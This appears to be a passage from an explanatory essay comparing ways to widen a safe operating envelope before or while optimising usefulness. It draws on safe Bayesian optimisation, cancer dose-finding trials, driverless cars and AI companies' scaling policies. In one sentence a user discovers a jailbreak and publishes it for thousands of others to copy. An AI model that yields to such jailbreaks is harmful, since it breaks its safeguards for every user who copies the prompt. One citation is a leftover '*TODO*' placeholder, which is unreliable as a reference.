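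GoOSE leaves that search to an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety, so Kim and colleagues class it as an add-on to other algorithms. It keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic set is the certified safe set that SafeOpt and StageOpt also use, and the optimistic set contains every setting that could still turn out to be safe. The optimiser proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If that setting is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tests it. Otherwise, GoOSE runs safe tests that help determine whether the setting is safe, until it either certifies the setting or finds that even accurate readings could not certify it. If the setting can't be certified, GoOSE rules it out and the optimiser proposes another.

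In the earlier autonomy example, StageOpt tested level 5 a second time because the result might have certified level 6. GoOSE would do this only if the optimiser proposed level 6. Suppose the optimiser always proposes the level with the highest upper bound on usefulness. If this bound is 3.9 for level 6, the optimiser will never propose that level, because level 4 has a usefulness of at least 4.0. If the bound is 6, the optimiser proposes level 6 immediately. GoOSE then retests level 5, fails to certify level 6, and moves on to level 3.

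GoOSE's safety guarantee is as strong as StageOpt's and holds for any rule that ranks the safety tests. GoOSE saves exploration when the optimiser ignores large parts of the reachable region. If the optimiser proposed everything, GoOSE would have to explore the whole region, so its worst case is no better than StageOpt's.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two. They scored each algorithm by its average shortfall from the best reachable setting. GoOSE's shortfall fell faster, and its advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe region has a longer edge for the other algorithms to explore. The paper shows these results only as graphs.

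This comparison favours GoOSE because it used the same function to measure usefulness and safety. Settings at the edge of the safe region were therefore the least useful safe settings, and tests there were mostly wasted. In an AI system, more autonomy or a looser filter can raise both usefulness and risk, so the best setting may lie close to the edge. Widening the safe region and optimising usefulness would then require many of the same tests, and GoOSE would probably save less.

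Other experiments measured how quickly an algorithm could find a safe route across unknown terrain. They compared GoOSE with the same team's 2016 rover algorithm, which widens the known safe area in all directions, regardless of the destination. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 40% as many samples as the 2016 algorithm. On terrain data from 16 places on Mars, it found its first route with 30% as many.

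A 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues, which pursues reward while it explores, needed 38% of the baseline's samples on the Mars rover task, but its exploration cost was only 0.7% of the baseline's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. The 2018 method minimises the cost of the path the rover takes to collect samples, rather than the number of samples, as GoOSE does. Likewise, a company's plan with fewer tests may take longer if each test needs a new contract or a new group of users. However, the 2018 method is not guaranteed to find a route when one exists.

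GoOSE assumes that each action has the intended result, but a rover can skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to actions with random outcomes. Its algorithm enters a state only if it can get there and back safely despite the randomness. It requires the outcome probabilities in advance, which an AI company rarely has for the behaviour of new users.

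### Evidence from tuning machines

Engineers have also applied these methods to industrial controllers, where each test takes machine time and a bad setting can cause damaging vibration. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) adapted GoOSE to a motor-driven axis of a kind common in the semiconductor industry in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*. They chose GoOSE partly because StageOpt cannot provide good solutions if stopped too early. This criticism fits StageOpt's trial on a paralysed patient, in which it was slow to overtake the physician. In the 26-week example, a company that widened first and ran out of money in week 8 would still be earning 10 units a week, while one that had optimised first would be earning 12.

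In simulation, König and colleagues compared GoOSE with an optimiser that learns where the limits are but may break them while learning. Over ten runs, GoOSE took 35.5 tests to converge and the other optimiser took 18, and both reached the same tracking accuracy. The other optimiser broke the limits five times, while GoOSE never did. Staying within the limits thus took roughly twice as many tests, even with goal-directed widening. The experiment did not include SafeOpt or StageOpt, so we can't tell from it how many more tests they would have needed.

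Later work on a similar machine suggests that goal-directed widening is not always better. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) improved SafeOpt to search a continuous range of settings instead of a fixed grid. On a real precision motion system, the new version tracked its target 30% better than what the paper calls a state-of-the-art safe learning algorithm, presumably the tuner by König and colleagues that served as its benchmark. It also needed a seventh of the computation of methods that search a whole grid. It kept SafeOpt's rule for choosing between widening and optimising, so the gain came from the finer search. Such differences between algorithms can outweigh the effect of the order in which widening and optimising happen.

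Faster exploration can also leave a smaller safe envelope. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) replaced SafeOpt's Gaussian process with a simpler estimate that averages nearby readings. On a simulated robot arm, the new algorithm explored the safe set faster than SafeOpt but ended with a smaller one. Whether it is the better choice depends on whether the best setting lies in the part it missed.

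### Stopping the widening early

A company can also widen first but stop once further widening could not improve the result. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed a stopping rule of this kind for agents that have to travel between the places they test, such as a Mars rover. Their basic algorithm applies StageOpt's two stages to these agents.

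Under the early-stopping rule, the agent assumes that each place inside the certified region has the lowest reward the evidence allows, and that each place outside that might still be safe has the highest. It then works out its best plan. If that plan stays inside the region even though these assumptions favour leaving, widening the region further is pointless and the agent starts optimising.

Suppose a company thinks its staff service could yield 11 to 13 units a week after optimising, and a customer service 5 to 20. The company keeps widening because the highest estimate for the customer service, 20, is above the lowest for the staff service, 11. If a pilot then lowers the customer range to between 5 and 10, the company stops widening because even the highest customer estimate is now below 11.

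A second version of the rule also accounts for the chance that an untried place will prove safe. If the company puts this chance at 40% for customer service, the optimistic estimate falls from 20 to 8, and the company stops widening without running the pilot. This saves time but gives up the guarantee of a near-optimal result, since customer service might have been safe and worth 20. Neither version makes the agent less safe, because both affect only when widening ends.

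Wachi and Sui tested their algorithms on a map of real Martian terrain, 40 squares by 30, with an artificial reward. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. A score of 1 equals the reward earned by an agent that knows the terrain and the rewards from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Widen, stop early using the chance of safety | 0.81 |
| Widen, stop early using the hopeful comparison | 0.78 |
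| Pursue reward while exploring (the 2018 method) | 0.59 |
| Widen fully, then optimise | 0.49 |
| Only widen | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. Widening fully before optimising did worse than pursuing reward throughout, but widening first and stopping early did much better than either. In this experiment, when to stop widening mattered more than the order. The score adds up reward over the whole episode, including the widening phase, so it penalises long widening, as the 26-week totals do. A longer episode would have narrowed the gap between full and shortened widening.

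In a second experiment on artificial maps, the 2018 method sometimes reached only a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. Wachi and Sui's early-stopping method achieved the best possible reward once it had switched to optimising. A mixed approach can therefore be ahead early on and still finish with a worse result.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) has a related stopping rule for controlling partly unknown systems. The controller estimates the system's performance under both cautious and confident assumptions. It explores around the region where the system would run best, and stops when the two estimates differ by less than a chosen amount, because better knowledge could then improve performance only slightly. A company could apply the same test to its forecasts. If the worst case for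 a fully developed customer service is 18 units a week and the best case is 19, another month of study is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Rules based on safety alone give the company a deadline it can calculate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* proves that its safety phase ends after at most |S| × N choices of where to measure. Here |S| is the number of states, including those nobody would want to use, and N is the number of measurements needed to be certain enough about any one state. If the agent has to travel, the limit on its moves is D times larger, where D is the longest distance between two safe states. With 100 states, 20 measurements and a distance of 10, this gives at most 2,000 choices and 20,000 moves.

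### Getting more from each test

SafeOpt and StageOpt usually test the setting with the greatest uncertainty, but a test there does not always reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose the estimate of setting A's safety has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate for setting B has a standard deviation of 0.8. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 at A and 0.3 at B. A rule that picks the most uncertain setting would test A, but one test there would reduce the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.95. One test at B would reduce it from 0.8 to 0.28. For a company, A might be a pilot whose few users give erratic feedback, and B a controlled test with consistent scoring.

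The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* chooses which safe setting to test by calculating how much each test would reveal about whether some setting outside the safe set is safe, and how much it would reveal about the highest usefulness available. Both figures are amounts of information, which avoids SafeOpt's problem of comparing intervals in different units. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, and the paper reports that it learns more than existing methods from the same number of tests. However, certifying new settings as safe is valuable to a company only if those settings are useful, and the part of the method that widens the safe set does not check this.

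*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* focuses more on how well the system performs while it is learning. The paper criticises earlier methods, including ActSafe, that guarantee a good result only at the end of training and may perform badly until then. Its own algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is safe but mediocre. SOOPER then runs a newer policy, but before each action it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

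SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned simulation in which a run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in. The new policy therefore learns to avoid such situations when doing so brings more reward. The paper proves that, with high probability, every run stays within the safety budget, and it sets a limit on the total shortfall in reward over all runs. That shortfall is close to what the company in the 26-week example cares about, because the company also counts the weeks spent learning. In standard simulated tasks, SOOPER beat the leading alternatives on both safety and reward, and it also worked on real hardware. The method depends on having a cautious policy that can safely take over in the middle of a task. A chat assistant can stop before its next reply, but an agent that has already deleted half of a customer's files may have no safe way to continue.

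### Exploring first and committing later

Research on bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, offers a well-known argument against separate phases. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, give the example of a company with two website layouts. The company can show them equally often for a while and then commit to the winner for the rest of the month, or it can keep choosing between them based on all the results so far.

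Regret is the reward the company loses by not always showing the better layout. If T is the number of visitors and Δ is the difference between the layouts' average rewards, then over a long run the best achievable regret is about

C · log(T) / Δ

where C depends on the strategy. The values below assume that the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1.

| Strategy | C if Δ is known | C if Δ is unknown |
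|---|---|---|
| Test for a fixed time, then commit | 4 | No suitable test length |
| Test until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep choosing throughout | 1/2 | 2 |

Committing therefore leads to at least twice as much regret as continuing to choose. With 10,000 visitors and an unknown difference of 0.2, the formula gives a regret of about 184 for committing and 92 for continuing to choose. Showing everyone the worse layout would give a regret of 2,000. Committing leads to more regret because a company that commits cannot change its mind if later results are disappointing, so it has to test for long enough to make a mistake very unlikely. During the test, half of the visitors see the worse layout.

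The result depends on a narrow definition of exploration. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that if the exploration phase could use any rule for choosing options, a strategy that kept choosing forever would count as explore-then-commit, and the gap between the two would disappear. Garivier and colleagues also found that committing works very well over short periods. In their simulations, strategies that kept choosing overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which means far more than 250 visitors when Δ is 0.2. A company that makes a dozen release decisions a year is far from the conditions in which the factor of two applies.

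Separate phases work less well when nobody knows how long a system will be in use. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) studied policies that assign treatments to people one after another. If the planner doesn't know how many people there will be, and so can't set the length of the test to suit, the worst-case regret of exploring and then committing grows in proportion to the number of people. An AI company is in a similar position if it doesn't know when a successor will replace its model. The paper adds that this result does not discredit randomised trials for other purposes, such as establishing whether a treatment works.

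A company can avoid the extra regret without constantly mixing the two activities. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that a second round of testing is enough. Its algorithm tests both options, uses the apparent winner for a long time, then retests the rejected one before making a final choice. By then it has a precise estimate for the option it has been using, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the rejected one. Over a long run, its regret matches that of the best strategies that choose afresh at every step. A variant for two options needs only a constant number of decision points, however many trials there are. This suits organisations that can review their choices only occasionally, such as those running clinical trials.

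These results apply only partly to the choice between widening and optimising, because exploring to establish safety differs from exploring to increase reward. The website's owner can show either layout at any time, and a wrong choice costs a little revenue. A company cannot release an uncertified system to the public to test it, so it cannot switch freely between options until widening has made them safe.

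Widening the envelope and optimising usefulness also call for different tests. In a bandit problem, trying the options that might be most rewarding is a good way to find the best one. Evidence about whether new conditions are safe comes from tests near the edge of the envelope, and pursuing reward gives little reason to run those tests, as Sui and colleagues' simulations showed.

Finally, unlike the website's owner, StageOpt commits only to a region when it stops widening and keeps choosing between the settings inside it, so the factor of two does not apply to its optimising stage. The loss from never revisiting a decision does still apply. A company that rules out a group of customers after a brief pilot is in the same position as the website's owner at the end of the test. Jin and colleagues' result suggests scheduling another look at the rejected group once months of use have shown what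 the current service is worth.

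## How drug trials and driverless cars order the two steps

StageOpt has been used on one person, a paralysed patient. Cancer doctors have dealt with the same two steps for half a century. Traditionally they widen the safe range first, by finding out how much of a drug patients can tolerate, and then test whether the drug works. Driverless-car companies mostly improve their software while they extend the conditions in which it drives.

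### Raising the dose to its limit

For a new cancer drug, the simplest operating envelope is a range of doses. Phase I, the first trial in people, widens this range upwards, starting well below the expected limit, to find the *maximum tolerated dose*. This is the highest dose with an acceptable risk of dose-limiting toxicity, a serious side effect that disrupts normal activities and needs treatment. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) describe the usual procedure, the 3+3 rule, in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*. Doctors give three patients the same dose, starting them at least a week apart, and count how many have a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle of treatment.

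| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Next step |
|---|---|
| None of 3 | Raise the dose for the next three patients |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more patients at the same dose |
| 1 of 6 | Raise the dose |
| 2 or more, out of 3 or 6 | Stop |

Traditionally the dose first doubles, then rises in smaller steps of 67%, 50%, 40% and finally 33%. A trial that starts at 100 mg would continue to 200, 334, 501 and 701 mg. When the trial stops, doctors take either the last dose or the one below it as the maximum tolerated dose. A phase II trial then tests whether the drug works at that dose.

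The rule is simple, but it produces little evidence. If one patient in three suffers a dose-limiting toxicity, Jaki and colleagues calculate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. Suppose the true rate at some dose is p. The chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the probability that none of the first three patients has a toxicity, and the second is the probability that exactly one of them does and none of the next three do. At a dose that would seriously harm half of all patients, the chance of moving to a higher dose is still 17%. Trials that use the 3+3 rule also give patients each new dose before any evidence certifies it as safe, whereas StageOpt never tries an option without such evidence. Oncologists tolerate this risk because phase I patients usually have late-stage cancer that other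 treatments have failed to control.

The continual reassessment method is a better statistical method than the 3+3 rule. It fits a curve of toxicity against dose to all the results so far, then gives the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, such as 25%. According to Jaki and colleagues, similar adaptive designs treat 55% of patients at the dose the trial is looking for, compared with 35% under 3+3. Even so, 74% of the trials in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review covering 2020 to 2022, used 3+3. The continual reassessment method makes widening more efficient, but it uses only toxicity data, so widening still comes before optimising usefulness.

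Going straight from the limit to the treatment dose makes sense if more toxic doses are always more effective. This is roughly true of traditional chemotherapy, which attacks many healthy cells as well as cancer cells. The best dose is then the highest tolerable one, so finding the limit leaves nothing to optimise. Toxicity also tends to appear within weeks, while benefit can take much longer to measure, so a trial that ignores benefit finishes sooner.

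### Modelling benefit and toxicity together

The statisticians Thall and Cook interleaved the two kinds of work in a design called EffTox, which estimates benefit and toxicity from the same patients. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* sets out the model. Let x be the logarithm of the dose, measured from its average over all the doses in the trial. Then

log(E / (1 − E)) = a + bx + cx²

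log(T / (1 − T)) = k + mx

where E is the probability that a patient responds to the drug and T is the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity. The trial's results determine the other letters. The x² term allows the estimated benefit to level off, or even fall, as the dose rises, while toxicity keeps increasing as long as m is positive.

After each small group of patients, the design updates both curves and ranks the doses. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* explains the ranking using a trial for myeloma, a blood cancer. The clinical team picked three combinations of benefit and toxicity that it considered equally desirable. A curve through those points set how much extra toxicity a given gain in benefit would justify.

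Suppose that clinicians would just accept a 40% response rate from a drug with no toxicity, and a 70% toxicity rate from a drug that helped everyone. With an exponent of 2, which in practice depends on the third combination, the distance of a dose from the ideal drug is

√( ((1 − E) / 0.6)² + (T / 0.7)² )

The ideal drug helps everyone and harms nobody. Both of the clinicians' limits are at a distance of 1, so a dose with a larger distance is worse than either. Four made-up doses might compare as follows:

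| Dose | Patients who respond | Patients with serious toxicity | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 52% | 30% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 53% | 45% | 1.01 |

If the highest acceptable toxicity rate were 33%, a search for the maximum tolerated dose would select dose 3. EffTox would select dose 2, because dose 3 doubles the toxicity and yields only two more responses per hundred patients.

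EffTox excludes doses that appear too toxic or too ineffective in the results so far, then gives the next patients the best-ranked dose that remains. It therefore raises the dose only when a higher one looks better overall, which is also a form of goal-directed widening. A trial that starts with overly pessimistic assumptions about higher doses can get stuck at a low one.

Khan, Yap and colleagues (2013), in *Practical implementation of an adaptive phase I/II design in chronic myeloid leukaemia*, chose EffTox because they expected the benefit of their drug combination to level off at higher doses. The design works best if benefit appears about as quickly as harm. In the myeloma trial, doctors could judge both within two four-week cycles. If longer survival were the only reliable sign of benefit, doctors might have to wait years to choose the next group's dose. An AI company has the same difficulty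 when it can see harmful replies at once but needs months to learn how much a tool helps customers.

### The case against the maximum tolerated dose

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started a programme to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. FDA's *Project Optimus* describes the problems behind it, including doses that add toxicity without benefit and side effects that make patients stop taking a drug that was helping them.

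The FDA's objection concerns newer drugs that act on a particular molecule in the cancer. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that these drugs may work as well below the maximum tolerated dose as at it, with fewer side effects. In the review of trials from 2020 to 2022, 48% of the dose-escalation trials never reached a maximum tolerated dose. When a trial finds no such dose, the company has often taken forward the highest dose it tested.

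Patients may also take these drugs for years, and constant mild diarrhoea can then give them more reason to stop than a severe reaction that passes. But under the 3+3 rule, researchers count only early, severe reactions. *TODO*, a paper proposing a new trial design, lists three cancer drugs for which companies changed or added doses after FDA approval: ceritinib, cabazitaxel and gemtuzumab ozogamicin.

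In non-binding guidance, the FDA now recommends that companies compare several doses before applying for approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison should be large enough to assess safety and benefit at each dose, but it does not have to prove that one dose is better. The FDA wants it done early because a poor dose could otherwise reach many patients, and such trials are hard to complete once a drug is on the market.

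This advice keeps the traditional order. Companies still raise the dose step by step, but they then add an optimising stage that many used to skip. The guidance also allows some overlap, since a company can enrol more patients at promising lower doses while still testing higher ones. Researchers have not agreed on how much overlap is best. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 722 papers on trial methods. Some of the designs randomise patients between doses during escalation, and others wait until afterwards. The review recommends neither approach, because the right choice depends on the drug and the trial.

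### Sotorasib at 960 mg and 240 mg

Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib is a well-documented example of the problem. According to *Drugging KRAS*, doctors in the drug's phase I trial tested daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg and saw no dose-limiting toxicity at any of them. The highest, which meant swallowing eight pills a day, became the recommended dose. But *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* found no evidence in the early trials that benefit increased with dose. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* explains that the amount of drug reaching the blood was similar from 180 to 960 mg because absorption levels off.

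The FDA gave sotorasib accelerated approval at 960 mg in May 2021, on condition that Amgen compare it with a lower dose. *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC* (Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 209 patients randomly assigned to the two doses.

| Outcome | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer worsened or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
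| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Interrupted or reduced the drug because of side effects | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Stopped the drug because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues later reported in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients* that quadrupling the dose raised the amount of drug in the blood by a factor of only 1.3, and that the trial was too small for a formal statistical test. A rough calculation from the figures above gives much clearer evidence of extra harm than of extra benefit. The higher dose improved the response rate by about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 20, so it may have had no advantage. It raised the rate of severe side effects by about 16 points, with an interval from 4 to 28.

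People drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Hochmair and colleagues, whose study Amgen funded, judged the balance of benefit and risk better at 960 mg, citing the higher response rate and longer survival. The US senator Dick Durbin wrote to Amgen that 240 mg had worked about as well with much less toxicity, and that the FDA's original review had not considered 960 mg optimal. Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA regarded the comparison as complete and that 960 mg would remain the dose. More than 15,000 patients had taken the drug by the time the FDA declined to give it full approval on the basis of a separate trial.

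The mistake was to treat the highest dose patients could tolerate as the best dose before anyone had compared doses within the tolerated range, though the trial did not prove that 960 mg was wrong. Widening the safe range first permits this shortcut but does not require it. StageOpt would have certified the range and then tested lower doses for benefit. An AI company would make the same mistake if it showed that an agent could safely work alone for eight hours and then made eight hours the default, without checking whether customers got better results when the agent stopped for instructions every hour.

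### How Waymo widened its operating domain

The industry defines levels of automation partly by a driverless car's operational design domain, the conditions its engineers built it for. On the scale published by SAE International, an engineering association, a Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only within its domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but no such car exists, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

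Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, has the longest record of widening such a domain. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. It has also driven in these cities with a person supervising at the wheel, so removing that person was a separate widening. Waymo has been slower to expand into new road types and weather. It still has relatively few driverless miles on freeways, and none of the cities in its safety data gets much snow.

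Waymo kept improving its software as it expanded. Before releasing a new version, it evaluates the software against fixed acceptance criteria and draws up a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. An update meant to give passengers a smoother ride therefore has to pass a safety review, just as an expansion does. Waymo thus interleaves the two steps, with a gate before each, a point it cannot pass without specified evidence.

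In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that its first million driverless miles had included two collisions serious enough for a police report. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

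IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers.

| City | Public driverless service began | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes compared with humans (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes compared with humans (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
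| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 million | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 million | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 million | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 million | −84% | +4% |

The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so their results could differ. The IIHS sample for Austin was also small. Still, the variation within each study is a reason to collect evidence in each new city instead of relying on an average.

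These figures have other limits. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and combines all its software versions, so it cannot show whether a particular update made the cars safer. Even 271 million miles are too few for a separate statistical comparison of fatal crashes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) points out that almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the cars to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes that inflate an airbag, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, have also fallen by 82%.

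Waymo defends its expansion partly with a RAND Corporation study, which estimated that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports widening as soon as a system passes its safety threshold, but only because human drivers keep causing harm while the company waits. A company deciding whether to release to the public a model that can answer advanced biology questions cannot assume that waiting would lead to deaths in the same way.

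### Cruise and the loss of its permits

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, began carrying the public in San Francisco in 2022. It added Phoenix and Austin later that year, and Houston in 2023. In August 2023, California regulators allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted its driverless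 service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The evidence is too weak to show that Cruise failed because it widened too quickly. The accident happened in San Francisco, where Cruise had operated longest, rather than in a newly added city. The suspension also concerned what the company had told regulators, which has little to do with the order of widening and optimising. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, but Cruise did not publish its mileage, so nobody can calculate whether its cars crashed more often per mile. A comparison of only two companies also cannot separate the effect of their pace from differences in engineering, management and luck.

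### Where AI models differ

A drug does not change between trials. The sotorasib patients took in the dose comparison was the same compound the FDA had approved two years earlier, so the results still applied. Car software changes, but Waymo's successive versions do the same job, and the company has had years to build up a record. An AI company may replace its model after six months with one that can do things its predecessor could not. Much of the old evidence then stops applying, and the company may never collect enough to measure rare harms in any one model. A long widening stage is harder to justify for such a model than for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades.

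Patients also do not search for ways to make a drug more harmful. If 1% of trial patients have a bad reaction, doctors can expect a similar rate among similar patients later. A company's AI pilot might go through 10,000 conversations without a serious failure, and then one user could discover a jailbreak and publish it for thousands of others to copy. The pilot's failure rate would have been a poor forecast, especially if the company had chosen customers it trusted. People do sometimes obstruct driverless cars, but they have to repeat the trick on the street, one car at a time.

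Testing a drug on a few people limits the harm, because the side effects fall on those who take it. Under the 3+3 rule, at most six patients receive a dose before investigators decide whether to raise it. A driverless car can injure people who never chose to ride in it, as Cruise's did, but only those near it. If an AI model helps one of 200 pilot customers develop a biological weapon, the number of possible victims does not depend on the size of the pilot.

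This also limits what AI companies can borrow from EffTox. Its trade-off between benefit and toxicity is reasonable because the same patient experiences both. When users get the benefit and strangers suffer the harm, a company cannot justify a more dangerous setting by showing that its customers find it more useful.

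## What must be shown before each widening

Several AI companies have written rules in advance about the safeguards that a more dangerous model needs. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compares these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies commit to stop releasing or developing a model if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. They also say they intend to test models at their full capability, because testers who underestimate a model could let it proceed without the safeguards it needs.

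### Anthropic's if-then rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, relied on if-then rules up to version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put in place a stated set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

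Under a rule like this, a company can optimise freely below the threshold, provided it tests often enough to notice when an improved model reaches it. This turned out to be difficult. The first version called for a sixfold margin, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model past the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been built to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. StageOpt faces the same problem, since using it requires knowing how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

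To meet level 3 of the rules, Anthropic developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. That month, version 2.2 of the rules excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. The change may have been sensible, because such insiders are very hard to stop, but a gate is less convincing if the company can edit a requirement in the month it has to meet it.

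### Why version 3.0 changed the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it did so partly because its models had come close to some thresholds and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

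The same thing happened with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating that research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

An if-then rule requires a definite answer about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the evidence is often inconclusive. Anthropic had dealt with this by applying the safeguards whenever it was unsure. This cautious approach resembles StageOpt's use of the lower confidence bound on safety instead of the best estimate. However, Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and safeguards applied under uncertainty are weak evidence that the danger is real.

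Anthropic's other reasons concerned acting alone. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the RAND Corporation judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers was currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined level 4 so that it was easy to meet, but said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

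Version 3.0 therefore has two lists of safeguards, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work, and estimates the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

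These reports contain more information than a yes-or-no decision about a threshold, and they cover how a model's safeguards work together. But the new rules are weaker when a safeguard is missing. That used to be a reason not to proceed, whereas now Anthropic can carry on if it falls short of what it recommends for the industry, though it has to describe the gap in its next report. The company also grades its own progress on the roadmap, and a report that appears every few months may come too late to affect a particular release.

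Later versions dealt with parts of this. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made clearer that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, but did not require it to. It also tightened the definition of the AI research threshold, which now refers to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of Anthropic's board, to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and required the trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and refined the procedure for reporting on individual models between regular reports.

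### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also minimize those risks sufficiently during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

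A company with a High model can keep training it while it prepares the safeguards for release. At Critical, the company needs safeguards before it can train the model further, so the requirement delays optimising as well as release. This is reasonable because the training that makes a model better at finding bugs for a customer also makes it better at breaking into the customer's systems.

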